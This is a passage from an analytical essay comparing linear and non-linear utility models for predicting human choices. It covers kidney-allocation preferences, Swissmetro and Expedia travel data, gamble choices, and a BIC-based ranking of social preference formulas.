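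On Community Alignment, the quadratic improved accuracy but worsened log loss. The two measures can disagree because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A model that always gives its favourite a probability of 0.60 and is right seven times in ten has a log loss of 0.63. One that always gives 0.95 and is right eight times in ten is more accurate, but its log loss is 0.64. The features were also already non-linear functions of the responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues computed them by passing the responses through a language encoder and reducing its output to 15 dimensions, so the "linear" utility is linear only in those dimensions.

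### How close to the limit?

No model can perfectly predict the choices of someone who answers the same question differently on different days. In the kidney data, 23 percent of comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and people chose differently on 6.9 percent of these. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the best possible accuracy on the repeated questions is 93.1 percent. The linear model reached 89.9 percent and the quadratic model 92.5 percent, so the quadratic model closed most of the gap between the linear model and that limit.

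The 2.6-point gain on the repeated questions is less impressive than it looks. Overall accuracy rose from 87.8 to 89.1 percent, so accuracy on all the other comparisons must have risen from roughly 87.2 to 88.1 percent, a gain of about one point. The repeated questions are also an easy test, because the training data usually includes the same person's answer to the same question.

Cousins and colleagues report that participants in the kidney study answered 60 questions a day for ten days, and that the same six pairs of patients came up twice every day. If these are the repeats that Wojtowicz and colleagues scored, the 92.5 percent describes performance on about six questions per person, which a quadratic with ten weights is flexible enough to fit.

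The limit depends on what the 6.9 percent measures. If it is the share of answers that differ from a person's usual answer, the limit is 93.1 percent. If it is how often two answers to the same question disagree, the limit is about 96 percent, and the quadratic is further from it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also asked whether curvature would matter to someone making decisions on the group's behalf. Suppose the true utilities are quadratic, but a planner gives each kidney to the patient with the higher average linear utility. The planner would lose 1.1 percent of the available welfare, measured as the utility gained over choosing at random. The loss was at most 4.0 percent in the other data sets. The two utilities rank the patients differently mostly in pairs where the group has little preference, so the planner's mistakes lose little welfare.

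### Thresholds in real and simulated kidney choices

A quadratic poorly describes someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents. The two-stage model of Cousins and colleagues can represent this person because it learns a separate score for every level of each feature. A feature's scores cannot switch between rising and falling as its level increases, and in the real data they can depend on the level of one other feature.

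Cousins and colleagues removed repeated questions, then fitted each model to 70 percent of a person's answers and tested it on the rest. They did this for 20 random splits. Study One had 15 participants with about 383 usable answers each, and Study Two had 40 with about 330. The simulated data contained 1,000 comparisons from each of five artificial decision-makers that followed rules people reported in interviews, such as applying thresholds or counting points.

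| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Additive model with splines | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Logit with a neural network utility | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Neural network classifier | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

(The two-stage figures are for the version trained on log loss. The paper labels the third row "Bradley-Terry", a name that more often refers to the logit formula itself.)

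For real people, none of the flexible models clearly beat the linear one. In Study Two, the two-stage model's 0.01 advantage in accuracy amounts to one answer in a test set of about 100, and the standard deviation of accuracy across people was at least 0.05. The advantage is also close to the one-point gain that remains in Wojtowicz and colleagues' results when the repeated questions are excluded.

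The spline model did worse than the linear model in both studies. The two-stage model can take many of the same shapes but did not do worse than the linear model, probably because of its restrictions. It does not let additional dependents help a patient at some levels and hurt at others, and a penalty keeps the scores from changing much with the level of the other feature. In the simulated data, where the true rules contained thresholds, the linear model did worse than both the spline and two-stage models. When Cousins and colleagues varied the training set from 10 to 100 answers, the two-stage model needed fewer answers than its rivals to reach high accuracy.

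One of the simulated deciders, DM1, gives a patient one point each for gaining more years of life than the other patient, having any dependents and waiting more than six years. It adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference in points. The two-stage model predicted 76 percent of DM1's choices, the linear logit 74 percent and the decision tree 68 percent.

Suppose half of all patients have dependents, half have waited more than six years, and the two patients in a choice never gain the same number of years. Even a model that used the exact rule would then predict only about 80 percent of choices correctly, because a patient with a one-point lead is chosen only 84 percent of the time and tied patients are equally likely to be chosen. A gain of two percentage points in accuracy is therefore a fair share of the possible improvement.

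### Why a weighted sum predicts so well

In a classic 1979 explanation, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that linear models predict well even with crude weights because most of the attributes that matter have a consistent direction. If more of a desirable attribute is always better, a weighted sum usually ranks two options correctly even when it gets the distance between them wrong.

A small example shows how often a linear utility can predict the same choice as a non-linear one. Suppose each patient has three features with levels 0, 1 and 2, and a person counts only how many features are above zero, while the analyst uses the sum of the levels. There are 27 possible patients and 729 ordered pairs, and the person prefers one patient in 484 of these pairs. The sum is higher for the preferred patient in 430 of them (89 percent), tied in 48 and higher for the other patient in only 6. Those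 6 are pairs like 1, 1 and 1 against 2, 2 and 0, where the person prefers the first patient but the second has the higher sum.

In the other 245 pairs, the person is indifferent, so any model's prediction is right half the time on average. The sum often predicts a clear winner in these pairs, which doesn't lower its average accuracy but does raise its log loss. Reporting only accuracy therefore leaves out part of the effect of a wrong curve.

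The argument fails when the best level of an attribute is in the middle. If a passenger's ideal carriage temperature is at the centre of the available range, a linear utility orders exactly half of the pairs correctly, no better than guessing. Curvature should therefore improve predictions most for attributes of this kind, such as the price of olive oil in Chile, and only slightly where everybody agrees on whether more is better and only the steepness of the utility changes.

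### Neural networks on travel and hotel data

Researchers found much larger gains when they began to put neural networks into choice models. The two best-known comparisons, from 2020 and 2022, both used the Swissmetro survey about a proposed high-speed line.

RUMnet was tested on about 10,000 answers from the Swissmetro survey and about 400,000 Expedia hotel searches with up to 39 alternatives each. The results are averages over ten splits of the data.

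| Model | Swissmetro: log loss | Swissmetro: accuracy | Expedia: log loss | Expedia: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logit | 0.842 | 62.3% | 2.482 | 30.6% |
| Mixture of linear logits | 0.764 | 65.2% | 2.434 | 31.7% |
| TasteNet | 0.568 | 78.2% | 2.092 | 41.3% |
| DeepMNL | 0.592 | 77.1% | 2.069 | 41.2% |
| RUMnet | 0.561 | 79.3% | 2.018 | 42.5% |
| Random forest | 0.523 | 77.6% | 2.712 | 30.9% |

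The RUMnet paper concluded that a linear utility is too restrictive to predict these choices accurately. But TasteNet, which adjusts the weights to the person and keeps utility linear in the attributes, predicted about as well as DeepMNL, whose utility can take any shape. TasteNet achieved 94 percent of DeepMNL's improvement in log loss over the linear logit on Expedia, and did better than DeepMNL on Swissmetro. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from adjusting the weights to the person, and little of it from curvature in time or price.

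Tests of L-MNL, with 7,234 Swissmetro answers for training and 1,802 for testing, support the same conclusion. On the test answers, a linear logit with the usual variables had a log-likelihood of −1433. L-MNL reached −1108, although its utility was still linear in time, cost and frequency. Its network used the other variables, including income, age, origin and destination. A linear logit that also included these variables reached −1322, so the extra information alone accounts for about a third of the gain.

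The gain might also be much smaller for new travellers. The Swissmetro survey asked each person nine questions, so if the researchers split the data by answer and not by person, most test answers came from people who also appeared in the training data. A network given age, income, origin and destination could then predict better by matching a person's test answers to their training answers.

The network was also less reliable with less data. L-MNL's developers repeated the comparison on a Swiss travel survey with 1,089 answers for training and 287 for testing. L-MNL did better than the expert's logit model when the expert's variables stayed in the linear part. It overfitted and predicted poorly when only time, cost and distance stayed there and the other variables went into the network.

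Later work has not always found such gaps: Neural-BSL, as we saw, predicted no better than an ordinary logit in 2026.

### Choices between gambles

Machine learning has had the most data on risky choice. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes the first extensive contest between psychologists and machine learning researchers, the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition. In a later competition with 210 pairs of gambles for training, fairly generic machine learning models beat the psychological theories.

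These were still small data sets for a neural network. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, 2019) argued that a shortage of data was the main obstacle, since human choices are so noisy that off-the-shelf methods need huge samples to predict them well. The paper introduced a data set of more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems. It also proposed a way to use less data, by starting with a model that already matches the predictions of psychological theory and then adjusting it to fit real choices.

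In 2021, Peterson and colleagues used data on this scale to compare theories, implementing several as neural networks. With the entire data set, an unconstrained network systematically outperformed all existing psychological theories. This is the strongest result for flexible models, but it doesn't quite show that flexible utilities predict choices better, because the network takes both gambles as input together and need not assign a separate value to either.

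Another of their models, more relevant here, keeps the structure of prospect theory but uses a neural network to learn the curves for prizes and probabilities. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) compares this model with short formulas that a search algorithm discovered, using 8,931 problems with about 50 human choices each. It reports an accuracy of 82.33 percent for the network model and 82.4 percent for a version of prospect theory that the algorithm discovered.

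Curves from a network with as many adjustable weights as the researchers chose predicted no better than a one-line formula. If both were scored on every problem, they differ by about six problems, which is effectively a tie. The best discovered formula used plain power functions for both prizes and probabilities. Its novelty was in then comparing the two gambles by the advantage each has over the other. For gambles, then, once the curve is non-linear, its exact shape seems to matter less than how people compare the options.

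### Comparing 526 formulas

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, searched a much wider range of formulas. They had 73 students play a game in which one player chooses between two allocations of points, each giving 1 to 5 points to the chooser and 1 to 5 to another person. The students also predicted one another's choices. The 526 candidate utilities combined terms for one's own points, the other person's points and the gap between them, with or without exponents, reference points and separate weights for losses.

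They ranked the formulas by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter to twice the negative log-likelihood, so a lower score is better. The BIC is calculated from the data used to fit the formulas, so the ranking doesn't test how well they predict new choices.

Exponents lowered the BIC by 1,303 on average across 125 matched pairs, more than any other feature of the formulas. The best formula had seven parameters, three of them exponents. It also raised the difference in points between the two options to a power, so, like Tversky's additive difference model, it doesn't assign each option its own utility.

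The case for seven parameters is weak, however. Stanley and colleagues fitted a separate set of parameters to each of the 73 students, so the winning formula has 511 in total, but the published penalties count only seven. The last column below penalizes every student's parameters, assuming about 94 answers per student, as the published penalties imply.

| Parameters in the formula | Negative log-likelihood | Published BIC | BIC with every student's parameters counted |
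|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2932.2 | 5,882 | 6,528 |
| 3 | 2764.5 | 5,555 | 6,525 |
| 4 | 2657.3 | 5,350 | 6,642 |
| 7 | 2525.6 | 5,113 | 7,374 |

Each row shows the best formula of its size. By this measure, the two- and three-parameter formulas are almost tied for first place, and the published winner is far behind. Stanley and colleagues checked that their method finds the right formula in simulated data, but they mostly used data generated by the seven-parameter formula. A criterion that penalizes complexity too little would pass that test and still choose an overly complex formula when the true one is simple.

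The finding about exponents holds after the correction. The penalty for one exponent per student should be about 330 points, much less than the average gain of 1,303, and the best formulas with two and three parameters both contain an exponent. But an exponent may capture how noisy a student's choices are as well as the curvature of utility. None of the seven parameters measures noise directly, and Stanley and colleagues restrict the weights to between −1 and 1. A larger exponent can therefore reflect less noisy choices, much as risk aversion and noise can be confused in choices between gambles.

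A single formula may not describe all the students. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two formulas, the one that had originally done best better described 36 students, while one that treats outcomes as gains or losses relative to a midpoint of 3 points better described 37.

### Better explanations without better predictions

A utility can describe how someone decides much more faithfully without predicting many more of their choices. For Participant P4 in Study One, who was hard to predict, the two-stage model was right 78 percent of the time, the linear logit 76 percent and a decision tree 70 percent. The difference between the two-stage model and the logit is two or three of about 115 test answers.

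The learned curves differ more than the scores do. The two-stage model and the linear logit both show that P4 cared most about the number of dependents and the number of alcoholic drinks a day, and hardly at all about past crimes. Only the two-stage model shows that P4 applied thresholds to drinks and decades of life gained in some circumstances. Both it and the decision tree show that a first dependent counted for much more than a second, and that decades gained counted only for patients without dependents. The linear logit shows none of these patterns, and can only give decades gained a single average weight, which is inaccurate for patients both with and without dependents.

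The small gain in accuracy is little evidence that P4 really decided this way, and Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the readability of their models with real users. The simulated decider DM1 provides a better check because its rule is known. The scores learned for DM1 did jump between no dependents and one, and again after six years of waiting. The linear model's weights showed neither jump, although it correctly predicted only two percentage points fewer choices.

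A model can also predict choices well but explain them badly. The random forest had the lowest log loss of all the models on Swissmetro, but its predicted share for the new line sometimes rose when the fare went up. A planner setting fares would do better with a model that has a higher log loss but gets the direction of the fare effect right.

Changing the model can substantially change estimates of what travellers would pay to save time. The coefficients of the linear logit imply 116 francs an hour, while those of L-MNL imply 64. (The published "value of time" inverts the ratio of the time and cost coefficients, so it is higher for L-MNL.) The true value is unknown, and L-MNL's better predictions don't show that its estimate is closer, since most of the improvement came from its information about the travellers.

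### Predictions outside the observed range

The person-by-person studies and the neural network tests all held out choices at random, so the held-out options resembled the ones used for fitting. These tests cannot detect the error that worries planners most, which arises when a new service is faster, longer or more expensive than anything in the data.

The traveller in the earlier example has a utility that is logarithmic in time and chooses the train over the bus 58 percent of the time. If the analyst has data only on trips of 20 to 40 minutes, a linear utility fitted to those trips predicts 61 percent. Both utilities give the train the higher probability, so their accuracy is the same, and the analyst would need a great many choices to detect the difference in log loss.

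When both trips take 80 minutes longer, the linear model still predicts 61 percent for the train, but the true figure is 42 percent. The linear model therefore favours the less likely alternative, and it predicts 42 percent of choices on such trips correctly, compared with 58 percent for the logarithmic model.

A flexible model would not necessarily do better here. A quadratic fitted to the short trips may turn upward before it reaches 120 minutes, and a spline or a network has no data to constrain it beyond the short trips. A curve of roughly the right form helps, but testing on a random split of short trips gives little guidance about which form to choose. Analysts can get some idea by fitting each candidate to the shorter trips in their data and scoring it on the longest ones.
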